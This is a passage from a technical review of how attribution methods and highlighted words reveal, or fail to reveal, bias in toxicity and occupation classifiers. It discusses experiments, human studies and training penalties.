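Here $f_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the label the model gave the original comment. Individual unfairness resembles the gap Garg and colleagues defined, but it averages the probabilities for the swapped versions before comparing them with the original, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a comment about Christians scores 0.6 and the versions about Muslims and Jews score 0.8 and 0.4, its individual unfairness is 0.

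The two measures can disagree completely. For example, suppose two hypothetical models score 200 harmless comments, half about Muslims and half about Christians, and flag any that score above 0.5. Model A gives a comment 0.40 if it contains "Muslim" and 0.10 if it doesn't. Model B ignores religion and gives 0.90 to any comment containing "bomb" and 0.10 to the rest. Thirty of the comments about Muslims and five of those about Christians discuss news of a bombing.

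| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, comments about Muslims | 0% | 30% |
| False positive rate, comments about Christians | 0% | 5% |
| Group disparity in false positives | 0 points | 25 points |
| Average individual unfairness | 0.30 | 0 |
| Change in score when "Muslim" is deleted | 0.30 | 0 |

In both models, the attribution score of "Muslim" matches individual unfairness but is misleading about the error rates. The word would be strongly highlighted in Model A, which would have no false alarms, but not in Model B, which wrongly flags six times as many comments about Muslims as about Christians.

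The disparity between groups also depends on the threshold. If a moderator lowers it to 0.3, model A flags every harmless comment about Muslims and none about Christians, even though its scores and highlights haven't changed. Ghimire (2025) makes this point in *How AI Fails* with a teaching tool that has an adjustable threshold, and argues that a seemingly neutral threshold is more worrying than the biased score itself.

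Real models show the same conflict. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT toxicity classifier on data that included copies of comments with the groups swapped. For race, this lowered average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the disparity in false positives rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the disparity in false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45. Training on the copies teaches a model to treat a comment the same whether it says "Black" or "white". Real comments about Black and white people also differ in their other words, so a model can treat swapped comments the same and still make more mistakes about one group.

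### Finding unfair predictions within a model

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can pick out a model's unfair predictions. They studied race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish) in two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They left out comments with insulting terms for these groups, since a slur can be good evidence of toxicity.

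The researchers trained two of their five models, the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, to label comments. The other three, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are decoders, which generate text, and the researchers prompted them to answer yes or no. They excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because most of the attribution then goes to the reasoning.

The test had four steps:

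1. Swap the groups in each comment and calculate its individual unfairness.
2. Score the tokens of the original comment with an attribution method. The researchers tried 16 variants of 11 methods.
3. Take the sensitive token with the largest absolute score.
4. Correlate this score with individual unfairness across comments, separately for each group and predicted label, and average the absolute correlations.

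The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments. "L2" means that the method takes the length of a token's score vector, and "mean" that it averages the vector's components. Comprehensiveness is again the drop in confidence after masking the top-scoring tokens, here in points.

| Method | BERT, correlation with unfairness | BERT, comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B, correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B, comprehensiveness |
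|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | not tested | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
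| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

Occlusion worked best on BERT and the L2 methods on Qwen3-4B. Averaging the components did much worse, as it had in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted tokens. Wang and colleagues think this is because the averaged scores have to get the direction of a word's effect right, while L2 scores measure only its size.

They describe the best methods as effective on both models, which is generous for Qwen3-4B. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variation in unfairness, but a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to only about 10%.

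Occlusion's good performance is also unsurprising, since the researchers measured individual unfairness by replacing words, and deleting a word is much like replacing it. A developer with a list of identity words could make the replacements directly, which takes one extra run of the model for each alternative group, whereas occlusion takes one for each token.

In one test, the correlations between the scores and unfairness hardly changed when the word list was incomplete. The researchers looked only at the scores of "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness by swapping 222 words for each gender. The pattern was also similar when two of the decoders classified the sentiment of 1,000 tweets that mentioned men or women.

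### Faithful methods were not always better detectors

On BERT, a method's faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness, was almost unrelated to its ability to detect unfair predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.04 across all 15 variants tested. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness but only a middling correlation with unfairness. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation with unfairness but almost the lowest comprehensiveness.

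Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a method that scores well on faithfulness may still fail to detect bias. First, faithfulness measures use the scores of all the tokens, while detecting bias depends only on the scores of the sensitive ones. A method could rank "idiot" and "stupid" perfectly and still be wrong about "Black". Second, faithfulness tests mask words, whereas measures of individual unfairness replace a mention of one group with a mention of another.

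They conclude that faithfulness is not a reliable guide to detection ability. The evidence is less clear for Qwen3-4B, where the same rank correlation is 0.56. Even for that model, averaged integrated gradients ranked third for comprehensiveness but was nearly useless for finding unfair predictions. A developer who wants to use a method to find them should check it against swaps on a sample of comments, whatever its faithfulness score.

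### Choosing the fairest model

The paper's other main test was whether attributions could identify the fairest of several models. For each encoder, the candidates were the ordinary model and six versions trained to reduce bias, and for each decoder, they were four different prompts. The researchers averaged the absolute attribution scores of sensitive tokens on 200 or 500 validation comments, ranked the candidates by this average, and compared the ranking with the candidates' individual unfairness on separate test comments. The paper also includes a small study with human auditors and an attempt to use the scores in training.

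Some methods ranked the models well in some cases, such as the L2 gradient for race and religion on BERT, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments was more reliable. For the decoders, it ranked the four prompts perfectly. It was also better at ranking the fairest candidate first, and often needed less computation. The direct measure had the advantage of predicting the same quantity on new comments, but a developer would have that advantage too.

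Scores that work within a model fail when used to compare models. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because methods for reducing bias change how a model behaves, which also changes the attributions, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

Attribution methods also usually compare a word with its absence, not with another group's word, so their scores can be a poor guide to unequal treatment. In the toy model with equal weights of 1.5 for "gay" and "straight", swapping the words changed nothing. A second model that adds 0.8 logits for "gay" and nothing for "straight" treats them differently, but if the two words are equally common, its average score is 0.4 instead of 1.5. A developer looking for the lower average would therefore choose the second model. Within a single model, the output may still change more under the swap in comments where "gay" has a higher score.

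Attributions did not help predict group disparities. None of the several score combinations the researchers tried, including the difference in average reliance between groups, ranked the models better than chance. The disparities measured on the validation comments also ranked them no better than chance.

Small samples may explain much of this. If a validation set had 250 harmless comments for each of two groups and a model flagged 10% of them, the difference between the two false positive rates would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. For race, five of the seven BERT versions had test disparities below 2.5 points, so a sample of that size would be too small to rank them reliably. Individual unfairness is easier to estimate because each comment is its own comparison. A developer who cares about group disparities needs far more labelled comments, which highlights cannot replace.

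### Asking a language model to judge

A developer could also ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or racial bias had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked it to list the five or ten words that had most influenced the prediction, and they counted the prediction as biased if the list included a sensitive word.

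For comparison, the researchers used a simple rule that flagged the half of the predictions in which a sensitive word had the highest L2 gradient score.

| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged (points) | Average unfairness, not flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
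| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient rule | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, all of them "toxic", and these were much less unfair than the ones it didn't flag. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 399 predictions it flagged accounted for only about 17% of the total individual unfairness. Asking for five words raised that share to about 70% for both judges, compared with about 98% for the gradient rule.

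Part of the rule's success may come from the model's confidence. As in the toy toxicity model, the same change in logits moves the probability much less when the model is confident, so a swap changes uncertain predictions more. The gradient of the probability is also larger for uncertain predictions, for every word in the comment and not only the sensitive ones. Comparing the rule with a ranking by confidence alone would show how much the scores of the sensitive words add.

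Both judges are also weak by current standards. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found that three frontier models became better judges when they criticised their own first verdicts. Performance improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. However, the paper's new tests were for a judge's own preferences for invented citations, confident wording and neat formatting. Recognising that another model's verdict would have changed if the group had been different is a separate task, and the swap can show whether the verdict changes without using a judge.

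### Good explanations and fair models

Some developers may trust a model more if its highlights look sensible, for example if they fall on the words a person would have marked. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) tested whether such models are also fairer. They trained RoBERTa models in nine ways on 8,000 short biographies to identify which of five medical occupations each person had. One was ordinary training, five were methods meant to improve fairness, and three required the model to select a few words as a rationale and base its prediction on those alone.

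The researchers measured fairness by comparing F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on biographies of men and women. They measured the quality of the explanations by calculating what share of the words marked by human annotators were among the model's top-ranked words.

The model with the smallest gender gap (1.0 points, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary model) matched the human annotations slightly less well (49.4%, compared with 52.0%). Across the nine models, the gender gap and agreement with humans were barely correlated (rank correlation −0.13). On a second task, predicting which human rights a European state had violated, one of the rationale models raised agreement with the reference rationales from 48.8% to 57.1%, but the gap between Eastern European and other states grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

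Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. Their nine models differed only slightly, so a modest relationship is still possible, but the results give a developer no reason to treat sensible highlights as a sign of fairness. The study measured how well explanations agreed with people and how faithful they were, not the scores of sensitive words, so it does not contradict the finding that those scores can reveal unfair predictions within one model.

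The quality of highlights can differ between groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared integrated gradients with human annotations of hateful and offensive posts. For BERT, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. RoBERTa classified posts more accurately than BERT, but its agreement with the annotations also differed between groups. A moderator might find the highlights more convincing in posts about women than in posts about refugees, even if the model's error rate was the same for both.

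### Why a missing highlight proves little

A model may treat men and women differently because of other words, even if attribution scores for "she" and "he" are close to zero. Brandl and colleagues tested this by replacing gendered pronouns in biographies with "they", titles with "Mx" and names with a placeholder, so no method could highlight "she". The gender gap in performance was still 4.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary model.

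They also trained a second classifier to predict gender from each model's internal representation of biographies from other occupations. It was right 93.2% of the time for the ordinary model and 65.4% for the model trained on neutral text. If the two genders were about equally common in these biographies, 65.4% is well above chance, so the text probably still contained some proxies for gender, perhaps mentions of a women's college. This doesn't show that the model used them to predict occupations. Gender could be predicted with 96.0% accuracy even from the representations of the model with the smallest gender gap, so how much gender information a model encodes is also a poor measure of unfairness.

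Removing gendered words helped a great deal when gender very strongly predicted occupation. In another experiment, the researchers kept only female nurses and psychologists and only male surgeons, dentists and physicians in the training data. The ordinary model then had an F1 score of 0 for male nurses, compared with 61.5 for the model trained on neutral text. Most models trained on this data also gave gendered words large attribution scores. Large scores were a useful warning here, but small ones would not have shown that a model wasn't relying on proxies.

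Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that there is a more basic limit. They call an explanation $E$ fair if its distribution is the same for people who differ only in their group:

$$P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\ A = a) = P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\ A = b)$$

Here $A$ is the protected characteristic, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains everything relevant to the task. Ordinary data include each person in only one group, so a developer cannot use them alone to determine what the explanation would have been if that person had belonged to another. A developer who compares average highlights in real comments about Muslims and Christians may be measuring a difference in topics. To separate the effect of group membership from the effect of topic, the developer needs an intervention or assumptions about what caused the differences in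 the data.

A developer can easily test how a single word affects a text classifier by swapping the word and running the model again. This test is less useful when membership of a group affects the whole text, including its topic and style, because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" does not reproduce what a Christian would have written. Popoola and Sheppard warn that developers can train a model to hide its reliance on a protected characteristic from attribution methods.

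### Disparities without identity words

Bias against a dialect is the clearest example of unfairness that highlights on identity words cannot reveal. African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets, Davidson and Founta, and used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect. The last column of the table shows how many of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive (Davidson) or abusive (Founta) received that label from the classifier.

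| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| Davidson | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Founta | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Founta | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it mislabelled inoffensive tweets as offensive about five times as often in that dialect. This is probably because annotators had labelled most tweets in the dialect offensive, so mistakes on the few others hardly affected accuracy. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the classifier favoured African American English.

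A classifier can treat a group unfairly even when the text contains no identity word such as "Black". Perspective, Jigsaw's moderation service, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. An attribution method would probably highlight "ass". A developer unfamiliar with the dialect might accept that as a good reason to flag the comment, since the word is often rude in other contexts.

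Other studies found similar problems with more datasets and models. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and the classifiers trained on each set predicted abuse at higher rates for African American English. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that models still flagged some dialects disproportionately after training meant to remove bias. In Ghimire's test of toxic-bert, a widely used open model, African American English received toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as Standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high.

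A developer can measure this kind of unfairness by comparing whole sentences with the same meaning in two dialects, but not by swapping a single identity word. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models often preferred the version in White Mainstream English, and their accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American texts.

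Comparing error rates between dialects is harder because the labels may be wrong. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the average rating for whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. A classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes appears correct. A developer should have people who know the dialect relabel the test tweets before comparing the rates.

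## What people conclude from highlighted sensitive words

Attribution scores can pick out many of a model's unfair predictions automatically, but developers more often look at the highlighted words and draw their own conclusions. In several experiments, how well people did this depended mostly on whether they had to judge the text or the model.

### Gendered words in biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people recruited online whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Each person saw 14 biographies with a model's recommendation and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. One group saw only the recommendations, while two others also saw LIME highlights, each from a different model. One model used 543 words typical of the two occupations, such as "faculty"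 and "kindergarten". The other used 214 words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering".

The researchers chose biographies on which both models agreed, so all three groups received the same 14 recommendations, eight of which were right. The six errors all followed stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

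| | No highlights | Occupational words highlighted | Gendered words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the model (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers mistaken for professors | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants rated the model with gendered highlights one point less fair, even though its recommendations were identical, so they were judging it by the highlighted words rather than its results. They also rejected its recommendations more often. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary of the study, puts the difference between the two groups with highlights at 4.5 percentage points.

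People who gave the model the lowest fairness rating rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. But the ratio of useful to harmful rejections was about the same at every level of perceived fairness.

The gender gap could shrink even if nobody became better at spotting mistakes. The models recommended "teacher" for six women, three of them teachers and three professors. Suppose participants reject 30% of these recommendations without highlights and 40% with them, whatever the woman's real occupation. With highlights, they mistake 60% of the women professors for teachers instead of 70%, but 40% of the women teachers for professors instead of 30%. Accuracy on the six biographies stays at 50%, while women's error rates move closer to men's. If the model's errors had gone against the stereotype, the same behaviour would have widened the gap.

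Highlights on occupational words had the opposite effect. Participants corrected fewer of the model's errors when it had labelled male teachers as professors, and both gender gaps grew. Sensible-looking highlights therefore made people more willing to accept stereotyped errors. A moderator could similarly trust a toxicity model because it highlights "bomb", even though it wrongly flags far more comments about Muslims than about Christians.

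### When the display shows only a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2024) tested whether people notice bias when the display contains a proxy instead of the protected characteristic. The task was to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, using short profiles instead of running text. The researchers added an invented gender to real loan records and made women more likely to repay late. A model trained on these records learned to favour men, predicting timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

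The 350 participants were again lay people. Some saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. About 60% of them also saw a bar chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction. After ten profiles, the researchers told everyone that the model approved too few women compared with men. Some participants in the university groups also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more profiles.

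The table shows how each change affected participants' ratings of the model's fairness and the ratio of their approval rate for women to their rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Feature shown | Change | Fairness rating | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Adding the chart | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| University | Adding the chart | +0.11* | −0.10 |
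| Gender | Disclosing the bias, with the chart | −0.01* | +0.09* |
| University | Disclosing the bias, with the chart | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| University | Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, with the chart | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| University | Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, without the chart | −0.42 | +0.06* |

Participants noticed the unfairness when the chart showed that gender counted against women, but not when it showed that a women's college counted against them. The chart made decisions less equal in both cases, lowering approvals of women by 13 and 7 percentage points respectively. Some participants who saw the chart seem to have treated the model's bias as evidence about the applicant, explaining that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

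Disclosing the bias helped participants who had seen the chart with universities, and those also told about the link to gender improved somewhat more. The extra gain of 0.06 in the approval ratio could be due to chance, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.035. Everyone received some disclosure after the first ten profiles, so practice and the survey's questions about fairness may also have contributed to the improvement. Participants who had seen both the chart and a disclosure ended up with about the same approval ratio as those who had seen neither, so the disclosure had largely undone the harm from the chart.

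Gendered highlights made people reject more recommendations in the biography experiment, but in the loan experiment a chart that included gender made them accept more of the model's bias. One likely reason is that the gendered model in the biography experiment highlighted almost nothing that could justify its answer. The loan chart showed gender alongside the size of the loan and the applicant's job, so participants could find a respectable reason to agree. Real highlights are usually more like the loan chart, since a word like "Muslim" tends to be highlighted alongside other words.

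### Judging a comment and judging a model

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used the Wikipedia comments described earlier. They showed 48 comments to each of 480 crowdworkers, who had to estimate how many of 54 other people had called each comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. To see whether highlights would help people overrule the model, they deliberately included many comments it got wrong, and its predictions fell in the correct band only 37.5% of the time.

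The highlights marked words the model treated as toxic, so a comment it classified as harmless usually had none. The table shows four of the six groups, with 80 people in each.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
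| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Showing highlights alongside the prediction saved two seconds per comment but left accuracy unchanged. When people saw highlights without a prediction, they flagged fewer harmless comments as toxic but missed more toxic ones. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked evidence elsewhere in the text. An attack on immigrants that contains no insult would be easy to miss in this way.

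Two other displays, one limited to the most toxic passage and one using words from a fixed list, did no better. The study was designed to detect a change in accuracy of about five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The comments in the study were also much harder for the model to classify than ordinary ones, on which a similar classifier was right 86% of the time.

A small study by Wang and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Six annotators looked at 48 comments that mentioned race and that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. They first labelled each comment themselves, then saw highlights from several attribution methods and rated from 1 to 5 how much the model's prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with individual unfairness, the change in the prediction when the racial group is swapped.

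| Method | Sign of the scores shown? | Correlation with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | No | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | No | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | No | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Gradient times input, mean | Yes | −0.08 | 2.44 |

If each comment counts once, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.64. No group saw the comments without highlights, so the annotators may have guessed some of the unfairness from the comments alone. Guessing cannot explain the whole result, because the correlation was much higher for occlusion than for averaged gradient times input on the same comments. The annotators found the L2 version of gradient times input easiest to interpret, but it barely helped them find bias,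 so developers should not choose a display just because it looks clear.

The two studies gave people different tasks. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to judge the model, which is what highlights give information about. Carton and colleagues' participants had to judge what other people would think of a comment, and knowing which words the model associated with toxicity helped them little with that. If a toxicity model flags "I am a gay man" and highlights "gay", the highlight suggests why the model flagged the sentence, but the reader can already tell from the sentence itself that it is harmless.

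Explanations that add information about the text may be more useful to moderators. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave participants a written explanation of the social bias that a statement implied. On toxic examples that were hard to recognise, expert-written explanations improved performance by 7.2% and machine-generated ones by 2.4%.

People may not learn from highlights on single texts how a model will classify the next one, even when their task is to understand the model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident. Practising with highlights did not make them better at this for a BERT model once the highlights were gone. They did improve when the explanation came from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, with one fixed weight per word. Developers may therefore learn more about a model's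 behaviour from a ranking of words over the whole dataset than from highlights on individual comments.

### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Another way to evaluate highlights is to compare them with the words that people would have marked. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, did this for a BERT model that recognises gender stereotypes. Three crowdworkers marked the words in each text that made it stereotypical, and the researchers kept the words that at least two had chosen. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, where $H$ is the set of words people marked and $M$ the set the method highlighted:

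$$J(H, M) = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

A value of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they share no words. The researchers repeated the comparison for hate speech and for film reviews.

| Method | Gender stereotypes | Hate speech | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
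| Attention | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Agreement between people and models was highest for hate speech, where slurs and words such as "kill" are strong cues for both. It was close to zero for film reviews, but the annotators also agreed least with one another on these. A long review can express the same opinion in many places, so two careful readers may mark different ones.

These figures probably make the methods look better than they are, because Jeyaraj and Delany chose for each method the cut-off score that gave the best agreement with the annotators. On the stereotype task, the words selected by SHAP, integrated gradients and attention also overlapped with each other by 93% to 96%, which is surprising because these methods often disagree. The cut-offs may have been so low that all three methods selected most of the meaningful words in a text.

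The study's figures on gendered words are also easy to misread. More than 95% of the words the methods selected were not explicitly gendered, and the methods rarely selected "he" or "she". But the researchers had discarded the scores for stopwords, very common words that usually include pronouns, so the result may not show whether the model uses pronouns. Of the words that all three annotators chose, 87% were not gendered, yet "woman", "men", "man" and "male" made up 84% of the selections. This is presumably because the first figure counts each distinct word once.

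A highlight can agree closely with people's judgments and still misrepresent the model. The toy toxicity model reacts to both "gay" and "idiot" in "You are a gay idiot", but a person asked to mark the toxic words might mark only "idiot". Against that annotation, a method that highlights only "idiot" gets a Jaccard index of 1 but hides the model's bias, while one that correctly highlights both words gets 0.5. For debugging, the most interesting words are often those that the method highlights and people don't, provided that a swap or deletion confirms that the model uses them.

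### From lay participants to developers

The biography, loan and toxicity experiments tested lay people, and crowdworkers also supplied the annotations for the stereotype study. Wang and colleagues' six annotators and the nine graduate students who searched for planted words in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study had tasks closer to debugging. No developers debugged their own classifiers in any of these experiments.

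Unlike the participants, who could only accept or reject each answer, developers can test a suspicion with counterfactual swaps before acting on it. Gendered highlights can therefore be useful to developers even if many of the suspicions they raise are false.

Technical skill is less likely to help with proxies. Someone can understand how a classifier works without knowing which colleges admit only women or which expressions are ordinary in African American English. Next to each highlighted word, the display could show how much more often the word occurs in texts by or about one group. The loan experiment suggests that this would help people recognise the unfairness, but that they may keep agreeing with biased predictions unless someone measures the outcomes.

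Reviewers should also label a comment before they see any highlights, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did. Carton and colleagues note that asking for a first judgement could reduce the influence of the model's answer, although it would use up the time that highlights save. A first judgement matters most for comments the model did not flag, because people who rely on the highlights may overlook attacks the model missed.

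## Repairing the classifier

A developer who has confirmed that a classifier relies on a sensitive word can correct the training labels, add training texts, retrain part of the model or train it to give the word less influence. The right repair depends on what causes the reliance, and some highlights require no repair.

| What the tests found | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raters labelled harmless comments with the word as toxic | Correct the labels and retrain | New raters make the same mistakes |
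| The labels are right, but the data contain few harmless uses of the word | Add harmless texts from other sources | The new texts differ in length or topic |
| The last layer gives the word too much weight | Retrain that layer on balanced groups | The fault lies deeper in the model |
| The reliance survives corrected and balanced data | Penalise it in training, or change the pretrained model | The model misses attacks on the group |
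| The word is a legitimate cue, but the model ignores its context | Add hateful and harmless texts with similar wording | The model learns the templates |
| Changing the word does not change predictions | None; try another attribution method | The test missed a proxy |

Repairs aimed at highlighted words achieve little if the model does not use those words. Ravuru and Srivastava found no sign that BERT depended on their lists of sentiment words in IMDB film reviews. When they then applied two repairs for those words, accuracy went from 92.1% to 91.9% with one and 92.0% with the other.

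Giving the affected comments more weight in training can make the problem worse. Liu and Avci multiplied the training loss by ten for every Wikipedia comment that contained an identity word. The average attribution score of "gay" rose from 0.272 to 0.353, and that of "homosexual" from 0.085 to 0.388. The extra weight applied to toxic and harmless comments alike, so it left the association between the words and the label unchanged but increased its influence on training.

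### Penalising attributions

An attribution penalty adds to the ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{task}}$, a term that grows with the scores of sensitive tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad L_{\text{debias}} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of sensitive tokens in a text, $a_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training, while a very large $\alpha$ makes the model ignore these tokens. The attribution method has to be differentiable because training adjusts each parameter according to how it affects the scores.

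The penalty applies to justified and unjustified uses of a word alike. Consider a toy model that reacts to "gay" only in combination with hostile wording:

$$z = -2 + \text{disgusting} + w \cdot \text{gay} \cdot \text{disgusting}$$

With $w = 1.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies three sentences correctly: "Gay people are disgusting" scores 0.62, "The food was disgusting" 0.27 and "I am a gay man" 0.12. But deleting "gay" from the first sentence lowers the logit by 1.5, so a penalty on squared occlusion scores adds $2.25\alpha$ to the loss. If training uses only this sentence and can change only $w$, then with $\alpha = 0.1$, $w$ settles at 1.68 and the model still flags the sentence, at 0.66. With $\alpha = 1$, $w$ falls to 0.33 and the model misses it, at 0.34.

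### Early results on toxicity and hate speech

In 2019, Liu and Avci penalised integrated gradients scores for a list of identity words. They trained a small convolutional network, which recognises short sequences of words, on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. The penalty lowered the network's score for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and raised its score for "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144.

The effect on real comments was smaller. The paper gives errors as shares of all comments, but its accuracy and F1 figures allow an estimate of the usual error rates for test comments that contain identity words:

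| Training | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 43% |
| Attribution penalty | 0.9% | 43% |
| Same placeholder for every identity word | 0.9% | 62% |

The penalty and the placeholder reduced false alarms equally, but the placeholder made the classifier miss many more toxic comments, while the penalty caused no noticeable increase. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their model also ignores identity words used as insults, and these test comments may contain too few such cases to affect the average. The penalty was designed to push the attribution score of "gay" to zero, so the score of zero after training is not independent evidence of a repair. The method also lengthened training from 1 minute to 30, or to 6 with a coarser approximation of the integral.

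Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, looked for a penalty that would leave justified uses alone. They used sampling and occlusion, which scores a word $w$ by

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\bigl[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the model's score for "hate" before conversion to a probability. A language model repeatedly rewrites the neighbouring words $x_\delta$, and the method averages the effect of masking $w$ over these versions. In the toy model with $w = 1.5$, "gay" has an effect of 1.5 next to "disgusting" and no effect elsewhere. If a tenth of the rewritten versions contain "disgusting", the average is 0.15 and its square about 0.02, instead of 2.25. A model that adds 1.5 for "gay" in every context would still incur the full penalty.

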